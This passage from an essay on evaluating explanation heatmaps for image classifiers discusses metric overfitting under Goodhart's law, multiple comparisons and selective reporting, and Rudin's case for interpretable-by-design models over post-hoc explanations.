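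A more serious concern is that authors will tune their heatmaps to the metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Picking the highest-scoring heatmap inflates its score even if nobody intends to game the metric. Suppose ten versions of a heatmap are equally good, and sampling error gives each average score an independent standard error of 0.02. The highest-scoring version will then appear, on average, about 0.03 better than it is. Choosing the version on tuning images and scoring it once on the test set removes this bias. Authors could still choose a method that exploits a weakness in the metric, so they should also report at least one metric that they did not use to make the choice.

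Reporting more metrics could also give false reassurance. If a paper makes 20 independent comparisons between a worthless heatmap and null maps, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level, and authors could highlight that one in the abstract. Naming the main comparison in advance and reporting all the others makes such selective reporting harder. Combining the metrics into a single score would not help, because there is no agreed way to do it and an average can hide a failure on the property the paper's claim depends on. A short statement of what the heatmaps failed to show may help readers more than reporting results to another decimal place, although nobody has tested this.

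Cynthia Rudin raised a more fundamental objection in 2019, arguing that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Dembinsky and colleagues cite this argument and note that some researchers recommend training an interpretable model on the same data for comparison. If it performs about as well, there is little reason to accept the extra uncertainty of a heatmap. A paper presenting a black-box classifier should therefore also report the accuracy of an interpretable alternative wherever a credible one exists, so that readers can see how much accuracy the black box adds.

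If an interpretable model computes its output in the way it displays, researchers would not need to test whether a separate explanation matches the model. They would still need the other tests, because such a model can use a hospital marker as evidence of disease. Someone has to notice the marker and check whether the model works without it.
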